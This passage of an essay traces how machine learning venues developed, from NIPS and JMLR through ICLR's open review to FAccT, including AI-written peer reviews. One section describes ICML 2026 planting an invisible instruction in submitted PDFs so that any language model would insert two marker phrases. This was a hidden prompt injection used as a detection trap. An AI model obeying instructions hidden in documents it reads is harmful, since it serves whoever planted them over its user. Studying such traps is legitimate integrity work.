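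After submissions opened, reviewers at first judged summaries rather than whole papers. In 1989, IEEE's *Call for Papers* asked authors for a summary of at most 1,000 words and a short abstract, which experts in the relevant discipline would referee. The *NIPS-90 CALL For Papers*, which Hanson (1990) posted to an online discussion group, asked for the same. In both years, the conference promised to publish the full text of the papers presented, but neither call mentioned a second review of that text. A referee can judge from a summary whether an idea is new and interesting, but usually can't check a proof or the details of an experiment. The refereeing therefore gave readers less assurance about the printed papers than they might have assumed.

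Both calls also ruled out parallel sessions, so that neuroscientists, physicists and engineers would hear the same talks. This limited the number of talks. In 1994 Lazzaro, who oversaw one area of the programme, told potential authors that about 5% of submissions became talks and about 20% became posters, which meant NIPS accepted roughly a quarter of submissions. Later studies associated acceptance rates like this with well-cited conferences.

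### A larger conference in San Diego

In June 1987, five months before NIPS, a larger open conference on neural networks took place in San Diego. This was the first IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks, which the engineers Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Bart Kosko had helped set up. Marks explains that the IEEE's local section had agreed to sponsor it before anyone dealt with the rule that local sections may not sponsor international conferences. To make the event legitimate, the IEEE formed a Neural Networks Committee made up of ten of its societies. The committee later became a permanent council with its own journal, and eventually a full society.

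About 2,000 people attended in San Diego. For Denver, Fesenmaier puts attendance at around 600, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) puts it at about 750. The International Neural Network Society also formed in 1987, and its journal, *Neural Networks*, first appeared the following year.

The study was for DARPA, the American defence research agency, which wanted to know whether neural networks were worth funding. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who directed the study, worried that the publicity was doing harm. He wrote that "hype and extravagant claims" made the work controversial among scientists, and that researchers would have to show that neural networks could solve certain important problems in a unique and superior way. Researchers could not show this just by filling a conference. Widrow called the Denver conference "an excellent scientific meeting", although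 he was not an outsider. Posner chaired one of the study's panels, Abu-Mostafa sat on another, and Hecht-Nielsen and Kosko were also panel members.

The San Diego conference merged with the neural network society's annual meeting in 1989, and the combined series became much less selective than NIPS. According to Marks, its 1991 meeting in Singapore accepted 448 of 543 submissions, or 83%. NIPS became more prestigious, even though the other series had started first, had drawn a bigger crowd and had the IEEE's support. Selectivity probably helped, since a low acceptance rate attracts readers and strong authors. But this comparison can't isolate its effect, because NIPS also moved into new subjects.

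The Transmitter memoir describes that move as a loss. By the mid-1990s NIPS had turned to pure machine learning, and its organisers increasingly treated neuroscience as an afterthought. In 1996 the memoir's author started a small invitation-only meeting for neuroscientists, modelled on Snowbird and also held at a ski resort. Word spread, and in 2004 he and his colleagues launched an open conference, COSYNE, with 200 participants. The neuroscientists who had lost their place at NIPS had moved from an invited meeting to an open one, as the founders of NIPS had done.

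### Two groups with one problem

For much of the 1980s, researchers who went to the machine learning workshops had little contact with those who went to neural network meetings. Dietterich told Mitchell that the first group came from computer science and worked with logic, rules and decision trees, while the second was familiar with signal processing and comfortable with continuous numbers and linear algebra.

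Dietterich realised how much the two groups had in common by working on NETtalk, a neural network that Sejnowski and a student had trained in the mid-1980s to pronounce English text. He trained decision trees on the same task and they did slightly worse, but the task was open to either group's methods. Researchers came to call this kind of task supervised learning. A program learns from examples with correct answers, and the researcher then measures its accuracy on a separate test set. Dietterich credits Pat Langley and researchers at Irvine, California, with pressing for separate test sets. Langley was also the first editor of *Machine Learning*, which gave him some influence over what authors had to show.

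Dietterich, who had read Kuhn as an undergraduate, calls supervised learning with a test set the field's paradigm. If he is right, machine learning did not follow Kuhn's order, because researchers with thirty different approaches founded venues before they found a common way of judging their work. The first workshop took place several years before the two groups saw that they shared a problem. The journal began in 1986, when even the original NETtalk paper did not use a separate test set.

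The venues may have helped researchers agree on what counts as evidence, since people who meet every year and must convince the same reviewers have a reason to do so. But Dietterich also gives a large role to practical work outside the conferences, such as Bell Labs' work on reading handwritten digits for banks and the post office, where a wrong answer was easy to recognise. Whichever mattered more, test sets made the field more rigorous, because researchers could no longer choose only the examples on which their programs did well.

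### The journal and the forty resignations

*Machine Learning* was the field's main journal for its first fifteen years. Kluwer Academic Publishers, a commercial company, published it. In 2000 a group of researchers founded a competitor, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), with Leslie Kaelbling as its first editor. They put every article online for free, and MIT Press sold a printed edition.

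On 8 October 2001, Michael Jordan, a professor at Berkeley, sent colleagues a letter, also signed by Kaelbling, announcing that forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board had resigned (Jordan, 2001, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*). The forty editors dated JMLR's creation to the spring of 2000, about eighteen months before they announced their resignations. By resigning, they showed authors which of the two existing journals the field's leaders now supported. The letter has often led people to tell the story in the wrong order. Open Access News' *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2004), for example, reported that editors who "jumped ship" from Kluwer had founded JMLR in 2001.

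JMLR had published articles before the resignations, so authors could look at them and send their next paper there the same day. A board that resigns without an alternative has to persuade authors to wait while it builds one, so the order matters to anyone who wants to copy the example.

The editors complained mainly about access. They acknowledged that a commercial publisher had been useful in the 1980s, when papers did not circulate easily. Researchers could now share articles over the internet, yet Kluwer charged institutions $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120. The editors thought these fees cut the field off from a much larger group of potential readers and contributors around the world. They argued that authors, who received none of the revenue, should at least get the widest possible distribution. At JMLR, authors kept their copyright and could post their articles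 on their own websites, and the editorial board controlled the journal's site. The editors also cited a precedent from 1999, when the editors of a logic programming journal resigned to join a new one at Cambridge University Press.

Eleven days later, Kluwer Academic Publishers replied in *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (2001), calling the journal's prestige "unequalled". The company said that *Machine Learning* published more than 1,300 pages a year despite rejecting over 55% of submissions, that more than 30 indexing services covered it, and that its revenue helped pay for new journals in other areas. Kluwer promised libraries over 15% more content in 2002 for a price rise of less than 5%, and kept the individual price at $120.

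Kluwer also partly addressed the main complaint. It promised to post articles for free on the journal's website as soon as the editors accepted them, and it encouraged authors to put their papers on their own sites before and after publication. The company presented this as part of its commitment to the field, not as a concession to those who had resigned. It did not say how long the free copies would stay up. Even so, authors who remained with *Machine Learning* could now share their work much more freely, and JMLR had lost part of its advantage.

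The argument was about who should own and read the field's research, and neither side accused the other of poor reviewing. The resigning editors assured readers that JMLR's peer review was rigorous, but they didn't claim it was better than the review they had done for Kluwer. Kluwer offered its rejection rate, page count and indexing as signs of quality, but these reflect demand for a journal more than how well its referees check papers. Since many of the same people had edited for both journals, there is little reason to think that a typical paper received very different scrutiny after the split.

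### How JMLR gained its prestige

The forty names probably helped JMLR more than anything else. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton, Daphne Koller and Stuart Russell, as well as Mitchell and Dietterich from the 1980 workshop. These people wrote many of the field's important papers, trained students and sat on hiring committees, so young researchers could see from their public support that a paper in the new journal would count.

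Free access also helped JMLR, because anyone with an internet connection could read and cite its articles, even in places that had no subscription to *Machine Learning*. Kluwer's new policy narrowed this difference in access but came more than a year after JMLR's founding.

Low costs allowed the journal to stay free. Researchers wrote and reviewed the articles without pay, as they did for Kluwer, and the board published them on its own website. Libraries supported the journal by buying the printed edition, which cost $400 in 2004, but this did not bring in enough money for MIT Press, which decided to stop printing it. Stuart Shieber, a computer science professor at Harvard, took over the printing through a small company, Microtome Publishing, and halved the price to $200 for 2005. A conventional journal would have been in serious trouble if it had lost its publisher after four years, but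 JMLR's readers could keep using the website, though its address changed.

By then JMLR could also show evaluators outside the field its impact factor, which Open Access News reported had reached 4.317 after only three years. The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles, normally those from the previous two years, receive in a given year. A dean who knew nothing about machine learning could use it to compare JMLR with other journals. The figure does not show how much of JMLR's success came from free access and how much from its authors' fame, and like any citation count it is a poor guide to errors.

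By 2001 machine learning had two established conferences, a fifteen-year-old journal and professors at leading universities, so JMLR did not have to win legitimacy for the field. JMLR succeeded mainly because its founders could draw on the prestige of people whom researchers already respected. A new field that starts a journal without such people can copy JMLR's website and copyright agreement, but it will lack that prestige. *Machine Learning* also survived the split and still publishes today, so the field ended up with two respected journals.

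JMLR did not try to replace the conferences, and it accepts extended conference papers if they add something substantive. Researchers can therefore publish quickly at ICML or NeurIPS and write a fuller account later. The Alignment Journal, in AI safety, has since borrowed JMLR's rule for extended papers.

### Proceedings for new conferences

A new conference needs a publisher for its papers. A commercial publisher may want fees or subscriptions, and a professional society may want some control over the meeting. JMLR provided a third option by adding a proceedings series, renamed *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) in 2017. The conference organisers recruit the reviewers and choose the papers, and the series publishes them free online. A first-year conference can therefore publish its papers in an archival series that machine learning researchers already know, as the first FAT*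 conference on algorithmic fairness did in 2018.

dblp's list shows how quickly the series grew. The ICML proceedings were volume 28 in 2013, volume 70 in 2017 and volume 202 in 2023. The series therefore added over 170 volumes in ten years, and ICML accounted for only about one a year.

PMLR volumes vary greatly in standing. In 2022 the series published the proceedings of both ICML and the first Workshop on Healthcare AI and COVID-19, a one-day event during the conference. An author can truthfully list a paper from either as a PMLR publication. A hiring committee that knows the series well will look at the meeting, but one that recognises only the series name might give the workshop paper too much credit. PMLR provides a permanent record, while prestige and rigour still depend on the organisers of each meeting.

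Archival proceedings can also deter authors. A researcher with a promising early result may choose a non-archival meeting over a small one that publishes in PMLR, so that ICML or NeurIPS will still consider the work. A new conference with its own proceedings needs authors who would rather publish there than at the larger conferences, or whose work the larger conferences would not take.

### A journal that does not judge importance

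The newest journal in the family, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), began in 2022. It accepts submissions at any time and reviews them publicly on OpenReview. ICLR, a conference founded by deep learning researchers, had used OpenReview for open reviewing since 2013.

TMLR asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are supported and leaves out the question of importance, on which reviewers often disagree. Two reviewers with different tastes are more likely to agree that an experiment lacks a control than that a result is exciting. TMLR's decisions should therefore depend less on who reviews a paper. The journal could test this prediction by sending a sample of its submissions to two independent sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did.

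The same policy makes acceptance less valuable to an author's career. Employers value a paper at a selective conference because it was chosen over others, whereas TMLR publishes every paper that meets its standard. A careful study with a modest result can be accepted, including a failed attempt to reproduce someone else's finding, but its author may struggle to impress a committee that considers how many submissions the journal rejected.

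Certified TMLR papers can now be presented at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, which gives the journal some of the prestige that its own criteria do not provide. The conference organisers evidently trust TMLR's reviewers to have checked the work. But they require no certification for JMLR papers, so only TMLR's editors still have to decide which of the sound papers deserve an audience.

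## Deep learning: the founding of ICLR and its open reviews

By 2012 machine learning researchers had two established conferences and two respected journals, but some of the field's best-known researchers founded another conference, ICLR. They worked on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They called their wider subject representation learning, because a program's success depends heavily on how its data is represented. Engineers had long designed these representations by hand, for example by writing code to find edges in photographs, whereas a deep network learns its own.

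Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal created the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2012, and it first met in May 2013. KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) notes that people often called it "the deep learning conference".

### Why the founders wanted another conference

On the conference website, *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*, Bengio and LeCun wrote that representation learning mattered to work on vision, speech and language, but that "there is currently no common venue" for the people interested in it. These people could already publish at NIPS and ICML, and vision and speech researchers had their own conferences, but there was no meeting where all of them would read each other's work on learned representations. ICLR was also meant to carry on an earlier meeting. In the ICLR 2013 call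 for papers, the organisers wrote that a track for short papers would continue the tradition of the former Snowbird workshop, the ski-resort meeting from which NIPS had grown.

Another reason was that LeCun thought selective conferences were bad at recognising new ideas. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a proposal from about 2009, he complained that reviewers favoured small improvements on established methods and could hold up an influential idea for years. He also blamed double-blind review for half-finished submissions that reviewers have to read, since authors risk little when nobody learns who wrote a rejected paper.

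LeCun's main example was SIFT, David Lowe's method for recognising objects in images. Two leading vision conferences rejected early versions around 1997 and 1998, and one of them accepted a later version in 1999, but only as a poster. The journal version came out in 2004 and, according to LeCun, was the most cited paper in engineering the following year. The case shows that reviewers can miss an important paper, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because people rarely talk about papers that were rightly rejected.

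LeCun proposed that authors post every paper in an open repository as soon as they thought it was ready. Any group of researchers could then become a "reviewing entity" and publish ratings of whichever papers it chose, and several groups could rate the same paper. Reviewers would earn a public score for the usefulness of their reviews. LeCun compared the system to a stock exchange in which reviewers compete to spot good papers early.

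The blog post *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* describes a debate at NIPS in which LeCun argued for the plan. Hanna Wallach objected that double-blind review is particularly important for people who are unknown or from unknown institutions. LeCun admitted in his proposal that this was the main difficulty. He answered that hiding names leaves other clues, such as a foreign author's English, and that reviewers would find it harder to be blatantly unfair in public. In the comments under the post, he added that reviewers also reacted to certain words. The first on his list was "neural", which does not appear in ICLR's name.

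In the same debate, Zoubin Ghahramani wanted any new system to look like the old one, or like a journal, because computer scientists already had trouble explaining their tenure cases to other disciplines. Daphne Koller suggested that reviewers judge only whether a paper was correct, and TMLR adopted something close to this in 2022.

### The 2013 procedure

ICLR used a milder version of LeCun's plan, with one reviewing entity, its own programme committee. The organisers set out the rules in the call for papers and in ICLR's *Publication Model*. David Soergel, Adam Saunders and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst built a website for it, OpenReview, and Soergel, Saunders and McCallum (2013), in *Open Scholarship and Peer Review*, supply some further details. The process went as follows:

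1. Authors posted their papers on arXiv under their own names by 15 January 2013 and then submitted them through OpenReview. They chose either the conference track, for papers of six to nine pages, or the workshop track, for two or three pages on very recent work.
2. The programme committee appointed reviewers, who remained anonymous. Anyone else could ask the chairs for permission to become one.
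3. Reviewers wrote their reports before they could see anyone else's. OpenReview published each report without the reviewer's name.
4. Anyone could comment on a paper or its reviews, but had to use their real name, linked to a Google Scholar profile.
5. Authors replied and could revise their papers as often as they liked.
6. By 15 March, the committee considered the papers, reviews and comments, and decided which papers would become talks or posters.
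7. Authors of papers given as talks could prepare extended versions for a special topic of JMLR.

The organisers gave conflicting accounts of whether accepted posters were archival. The call for papers promised that every accepted conference paper would enter the official proceedings, and that only papers they turned down would be non-archival. *Publication Model* said that everything outside the JMLR selection was non-archival, so authors could still submit an accepted poster to another conference. The difference would have mattered to authors deciding whether to risk a good result on a new meeting.

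The organisers said their model "dissociates dissemination from evaluation". At an ordinary conference, the committee decides both whether to approve a paper and whether people can read it. At ICLR, anyone could read a paper from the day its author posted it, so the committee decided only whether to approve it. An author whose paper was wrongly rejected lost some prestige but still had readers and a public record of when the work was posted. The NeurIPS experiments with two committees later showed that such decisions involve a good deal of luck, which is a reason to let less depend on them.

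Submitting to a new conference is risky for authors, and the founders reduced the risk in several ways. ICLR shared a site in Scottsdale, Arizona, with AISTATS, an established conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, so people could attend both on one trip. Authors could submit a rejected paper elsewhere, although its reviews stayed online. The JMLR issue offered a journal article to authors whose universities wanted one, much as Ghahramani had advised. Bengio had also signed the 2001 letter supporting JMLR, and Hinton was an invited speaker. A student could reasonably expect influential researchers in the field to read an ICLR paper.

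In 2012 a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and they published the work at NIPS. Kuhn would expect roughly this order, with the achievement first and the specialist venue, in this case ICLR, soon after. Deep learning did not owe its recognition to ICLR, which had more influence on how machine learning researchers review papers.

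### What open review changed

According to a count by Soergel and colleagues, ICLR received 67 papers and 178 reviews in its first year, or fewer than three reviews per paper. Authors wrote 119 responses, and the anonymous reviewers followed up 19 times. Conference participants made only 20 comments on papers that they had neither written nor reviewed. Nine papers received comments from people with no connection to the conference. One of these people found an important mistake in a proof, and the authors revised it.

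The organisers called the experiment an "unmitigated success". Open review caught at least one error that the official reviewers had apparently missed and that might never have been found in a closed review. But ICLR did not also send the papers to a closed committee, so the numbers can't show whether open review found more errors overall. Part of LeCun's argument was that readers would go on correcting papers for as long as anyone was interested in them, but at ICLR the comments almost stopped once the committee had announced its decisions.

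Public reviews also let outsiders study the conference, a benefit that took longer to appear. Huang used ICLR's public scores to estimate how consistent its decisions are, as did Arbuzov and colleagues. At a conference that keeps its reviews private, only the organisers can do this kind of work.

ICLR kept much of the 2013 design as it grew. Its post on submission policies for 2027 lists public discussion, revision during review and the publication of rejected papers among its long-standing practices. However, reviewing is now double-blind, so authors' names are no longer shown during review. OpenReview reveals them at the end, including those on rejected papers. Soergel and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that this combination might be worth testing. It gives some protection to the unknown authors Wallach mentioned, and still holds people accountable for what they submit, though only after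 review.

More conferences adopted the OpenReview software than adopted open reviewing. The software's developers did not know which rules were best, so they let each venue decide who could see what and when. A conference could use OpenReview and still keep its reviews secret. When asked how he would get people to use a new system, LeCun had proposed having a couple of major conferences require it. In 2026 NeurIPS required every author and reviewer to have an OpenReview profile.

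### From 67 submissions to tens of thousands

ICLR received 490 submissions in 2017, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*. By the mid-2020s, all three mainstream conferences were handling far more papers than their founders could have planned for.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
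| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | about 24,400 | 6,352 | 26% |

The 2025 figures come from ICLR's fact sheet and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2026, ICLR's totals come from ICLR (2026). ICML's submission count comes from the news site AI Productivity, and its number of accepted papers comes from Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. They also report that NeurIPS accepted 7,896 main-track papers in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025.

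The acceptance rates look steady, but they depend on which papers one counts. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, and the chairs rejected 779 without full review. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, or 27% of all submissions. The withdrawn papers had the lowest average scores in Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, so many authors probably withdrew after reading their reviews. A hiring committee that judges ICLR's selectivity by the 27% rate is including those papers.

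Growth made reviewing harder. NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and it recruited more self-nominated area chairs, so more of them were new to the job. The programme chairs wrote that growth made decisions noisier. They also noticed reviewers raising scores to end arguments with authors, then staying silent or criticising the papers in private. Those authors would have thought the objections were settled.

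The organisers also had to guard against fraud. Groups of authors had used bidding to review each other's papers, so NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' bids and more on software that matches a reviewer's past papers to the submission. At the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described an attack on such software that tried to move a reviewer from 1,001st place in the ranking for a chosen paper into the top three, and succeeded 58% of the time. OpenReview has since adopted defences that Shah's group proposed. Shah and other colleagues had also found 94 fake reviewer profiles with verified email addresses from reputable universities.

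Bengio later complained in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* that his group faced a conference deadline roughly every two months, and that doctoral students finished with at least 50% more papers than they would have twenty or thirty years earlier. One of those deadlines was for ICLR, which he had founded partly to speed up research.

### Reviews written by AI

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher with a paper under review at ICLR, received wordy reviews that were full of bullet points and asked for unusual statistics. He offered a reward on social media to anyone who would scan the whole conference for AI-written text. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, replied the next day, according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-generated and found some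 sign of AI in more than half.

Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but when it tested its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated. The 21% is therefore more trustworthy than the larger figure, which includes reviewers who only had a chatbot tidy up their prose. The 21% doesn't show that ICLR is worse than its rivals, because Pangram was able to scan ICLR's reviews due to their being public.

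ICLR already required reviewers to disclose AI use and held them responsible for whatever the AI wrote. The chairs ran two detectors over all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as fully AI-generated, but let the area chairs judge their quality. The chairs were stricter with authors. They searched every submission for references to papers that don't exist, had at least three people check each suspicious case, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference.

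For 2026, ICML tried to identify reviewers who broke its rules on language models. It had two policies, one forbidding reviewers to use language models and one allowing them to use a model to understand a paper or polish a review. Reviewers who strongly preferred the second policy did not have to follow the first. The chairs put an instruction in each submitted PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

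*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, submitted by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Many were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers. The trap was crude, since it mostly caught people who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer.

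Far more people had broken the rule. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed ICML reviewers anonymously and received 1,486 responses. Among respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, while 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

The survey accompanied an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of the two policies. The policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. The experiment does not show that AI reviewing is harmless, because so many reviewers ignored the ban that the two groups differed less in practice than the policies did on paper, and neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate the entire review to AI.

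AI might also improve reviews. In a trial covering about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, organisers randomly chose which reviewers would receive private AI feedback, mostly suggestions to be more specific. Nitya Thakkar of Stanford University told the session run by Khuong and colleagues that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback changed their reviews, about 17 percentage points more than among those who received none. Human judges preferred the revised versions, but acceptance rates did not change significantly.

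That preference deserves some caution. Shah described another randomised experiment, in which researchers padded reviews with useless repetition. People rated the padded reviews 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. If people mistake length for quality, a chatbot can easily produce reviews that look conscientious. A better test is whether reviewers find mistakes planted in a paper, and Shah's group has started to build collections of such papers.

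### The identity leak

Publishing reviews is safe for reviewers only if they stay anonymous. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions in a file that was circulating online. The next morning, the organisers found that one person had posted reviewers' names in public comments on 600 papers.

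Some authors and reviewers tried to make deals, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The bug might have been exploited since 11 November, so the organisers could not tell whether arguments or threats had changed scores during the discussion. They stopped the discussion, restored every review to its earlier version and gave each paper a new area chair. The new chairs had to read what authors and reviewers had already written and work out where the discussion would have led.

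ICLR therefore lost much of the exchange between authors and reviewers that had distinguished it since 2013. An author who had spent two weeks persuading a reviewer to raise a score had to hope that the new area chair would also be persuaded. The organisers later reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years. This suggests that the new area chairs did not act erratically, but it doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

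The leak also exposed a weakness in having so many conferences use one website. The bug was in OpenReview itself, so it could reveal names from other venues too. ICLR continued to use OpenReview, and had committed earlier that year to doubling its regular contribution to it.

### Prestige after the growth

ICLR's prestige survived all of this. By the deadline for its 2027 conference, ten months after the leak, authors had submitted about 60,000 papers, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). The post included a screenshot from another researcher, Denny Zhou, who wrote that this was more than in all previous years combined. At the 2026 rate of almost four reviews per submission, ICLR would have needed about 230,000 reviews. The conference asked for fewer reviews per paper, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that this made its decisions less consistent.

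It is less clear whether reviewing itself has become worse. Huang found no reliable trend in the consistency of ICLR's decisions up to 2025. Nobody has measured how many serious errors reviewers missed in 2013 and in 2026, and the papers have changed as well. Authors submit because they want the credit, which employers continue to give, so the growth in submissions doesn't show that they have checked the quality of reviewing and approve of it. ICLR's 2027 chairs acknowledge the role of this credit, listing help with decisions about jobs, tenure and grants among the purposes of peer review.

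The chairs tried to limit submissions before the deadline. No author could appear on more than 20 papers, a number the chairs called far from reasonable but chose partly to protect junior researchers in large groups. Each author could also appear on only one paper that had no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026 about a fifth of submissions had been of this kind. ICLR had rejected a quarter of those without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The chairs acknowledged that newcomers could get around the rule by offering authorship to a qualified reviewer who had not worked on the paper.

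For 2026, ICML also required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and anyone with four or more submissions had to help run the review process. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. In 2026, it also required people to write most of the text of its position papers, which argue for a view, and restricted AI to tasks such as copy-editing (NeurIPS, 2026).

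Some authors had evidently not read their own submissions. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with unfinished results. Some results were blank, and others had notes calling the numbers placeholders. One paper's tables contained "simulated placeholder results" meant to be replaced with real ones. Shah warned that such notes do not prove that anyone used AI or meant to deceive.

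In 2009, LeCun considered the danger of "a deluge of terrible papers" and thought it unlikely. He argued that posting a paper would count for nothing on a CV and that authors would not want their names on bad work. ICLR's chairs still rely on the second argument when they reveal the names on rejected papers. The first never applied to ICLR, because it kept a single committee whose approval does count on a CV. By 2026, authors could also produce something that looked like a paper in very little time, and for many of them a one in four chance of acceptance outweighed the embarrassment of a public rejection.

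## Algorithmic fairness: from the FAT/ML workshop to the FAccT conference

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, treat some groups of people worse than others. Its main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which grew out of a one-day workshop at NIPS. ICLR's founders wanted a meeting for people who already published at machine learning conferences, but fairness researchers also needed to include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, many of whom get little credit for a conference paper.

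### From workshop to conference

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the workshop, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Hardt and Barocas (2014) pointed out in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* that a review for President Obama had concluded that year that big data could harm society in ways beyond privacy. They could therefore show machine learning researchers that people outside computer science were already worried. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a data scientist who had left a job in 2011 to study these questions, when apparently nobody else was paying attention, was delighted that the workshop existed at all.

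Meeting at NIPS gave the organisers an audience of machine learning researchers without having to run a conference, but authors got very little that an employer would count. By its fifth meeting, alongside ICML in Stockholm in July 2018, FAT/ML limited papers to four pages and posted the accepted ones on its website as non-archival papers. Four pages may be enough for a theorem or an experiment, but a legal scholar would struggle to fit in an argument about discrimination law.

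Barocas was also general chair of an independent conference, FAT\*, which first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, explains that the asterisk, pronounced "star", is a programmer's wildcard. It stood for all the subjects earlier workshops had covered, including recommender systems and machine learning.

In a press release still on FAccT's website, the organisers said they wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars from law, public policy and the social sciences. A machine learning conference was a poor place to do this because legal scholars had little reason to attend, and machine learning researchers would review any full paper they submitted. FAT* divided its submissions into six areas, each with its own chairs. One area covered law, policy and social science, and its co-chair, the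 social scientist danah boyd, advertised the conference on a mailing list for internet researchers. FAT/ML still met at ICML five months after the first FAT*, so the founders had not broken with the machine learning conferences.

A committee of 46 chose 17 papers for the first FAT* meeting, and the organisers expected over 450 people. In the following year's call for papers (*CFP*), they reported that the meeting had sold out and that 25% of submissions had been accepted, which implies there were about 70. One best paper award went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and another to a case study of software that helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, said the case study's mix of statistics and social context was what the organisers hoped to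 encourage.

Independence also allowed the organisers to publish proceedings. *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) is volume 81 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR). According to a historical note on FAccT's own website, the papers appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the journal that started the PMLR series. This is an error, and a hiring committee could easily make it too if the conference's own organisers did.

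In 2019 FAT* became affiliated with the ACM and moved its proceedings to the ACM Digital Library, where computer scientists from every area look for papers. The ACM also took on the financial risk. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, explain that the ACM covers any loss and keeps any surplus. In 2022 it charged the conference a fee of $110,000 but also contributed $223,000 from a special fund. The last step was only a change of name, from FAT* to FAccT, immediately after the 2020 meeting in Barcelona.

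### Publishing a paper or only its abstract

From the start, authors could choose archival or non-archival publication. The proceedings included the full text of accepted archival papers but only the abstracts of accepted non-archival ones, so authors could still send a non-archival paper to a journal that refuses previously published work. In her announcement to internet researchers, boyd called the non-archival option "key" for anyone who wanted to publish in a journal.

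FAT* held archival and non-archival papers to the same standard and did not tell reviewers which kind they were reading. Authors had to present both kinds at the conference. Unlike most workshop papers, a non-archival FAT* paper was as long as an archival one and had passed a full review, so its author could accurately list it as a peer-reviewed conference presentation while a law review considered the full text. In 2019 the organisers also began to accept short versions of papers already under review at a journal. They advised those authors to choose the non-archival option and made them responsible for following the journal's rules.

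The choice has hardly changed since. For the 2026 meeting, FAccT (2026) required authors to choose when they registered an abstract and didn't let them switch later. It expected non-archival papers to be ready for publication, but let their authors use the reference style of their own discipline, such as the Bluebook, the standard guide to American legal citation. FAccT still didn't tell reviewers which papers were non-archival, though they could probably guess from Bluebook citations. FAccT kept the same rules for 2027 and stated in that year's call for papers that computer scientists consider reviewed proceedings as rigorous as journals, much as Patterson, Snyder and Ullman had argued in 1999.

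Most authors have chosen to publish in full. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) counted 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, of which 38, or 17%, appeared only as abstracts. The abstract-only option may still have mattered a good deal to those papers' authors, but the count can't show how many of them would not have submitted without it.

The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), which has met since 1999, has a similar problem. Its computer scientists want full papers in the proceedings, while many economics journals won't consider results that have already appeared there. Under EC's *Call for Contributions* for 2026, authors may publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, and they must keep the link working for at least two years. EC had the same rule in 2020.

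EC's version is more flexible than FAccT's. Authors choose only after the committee has accepted their paper, so reviewers can't know which option they will choose. They may also submit a paper that is under review at a journal, if the journal has neither accepted it nor asked for a revision. After acceptance, they can have EC's reviews forwarded to journals, including the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*, two of the most prestigious in economics. Economists can therefore get some benefit from EC's reviews even at a journal that gives no credit for the conference itself. However, authors who publish only an abstract cannot submit the paper to another archival conference.

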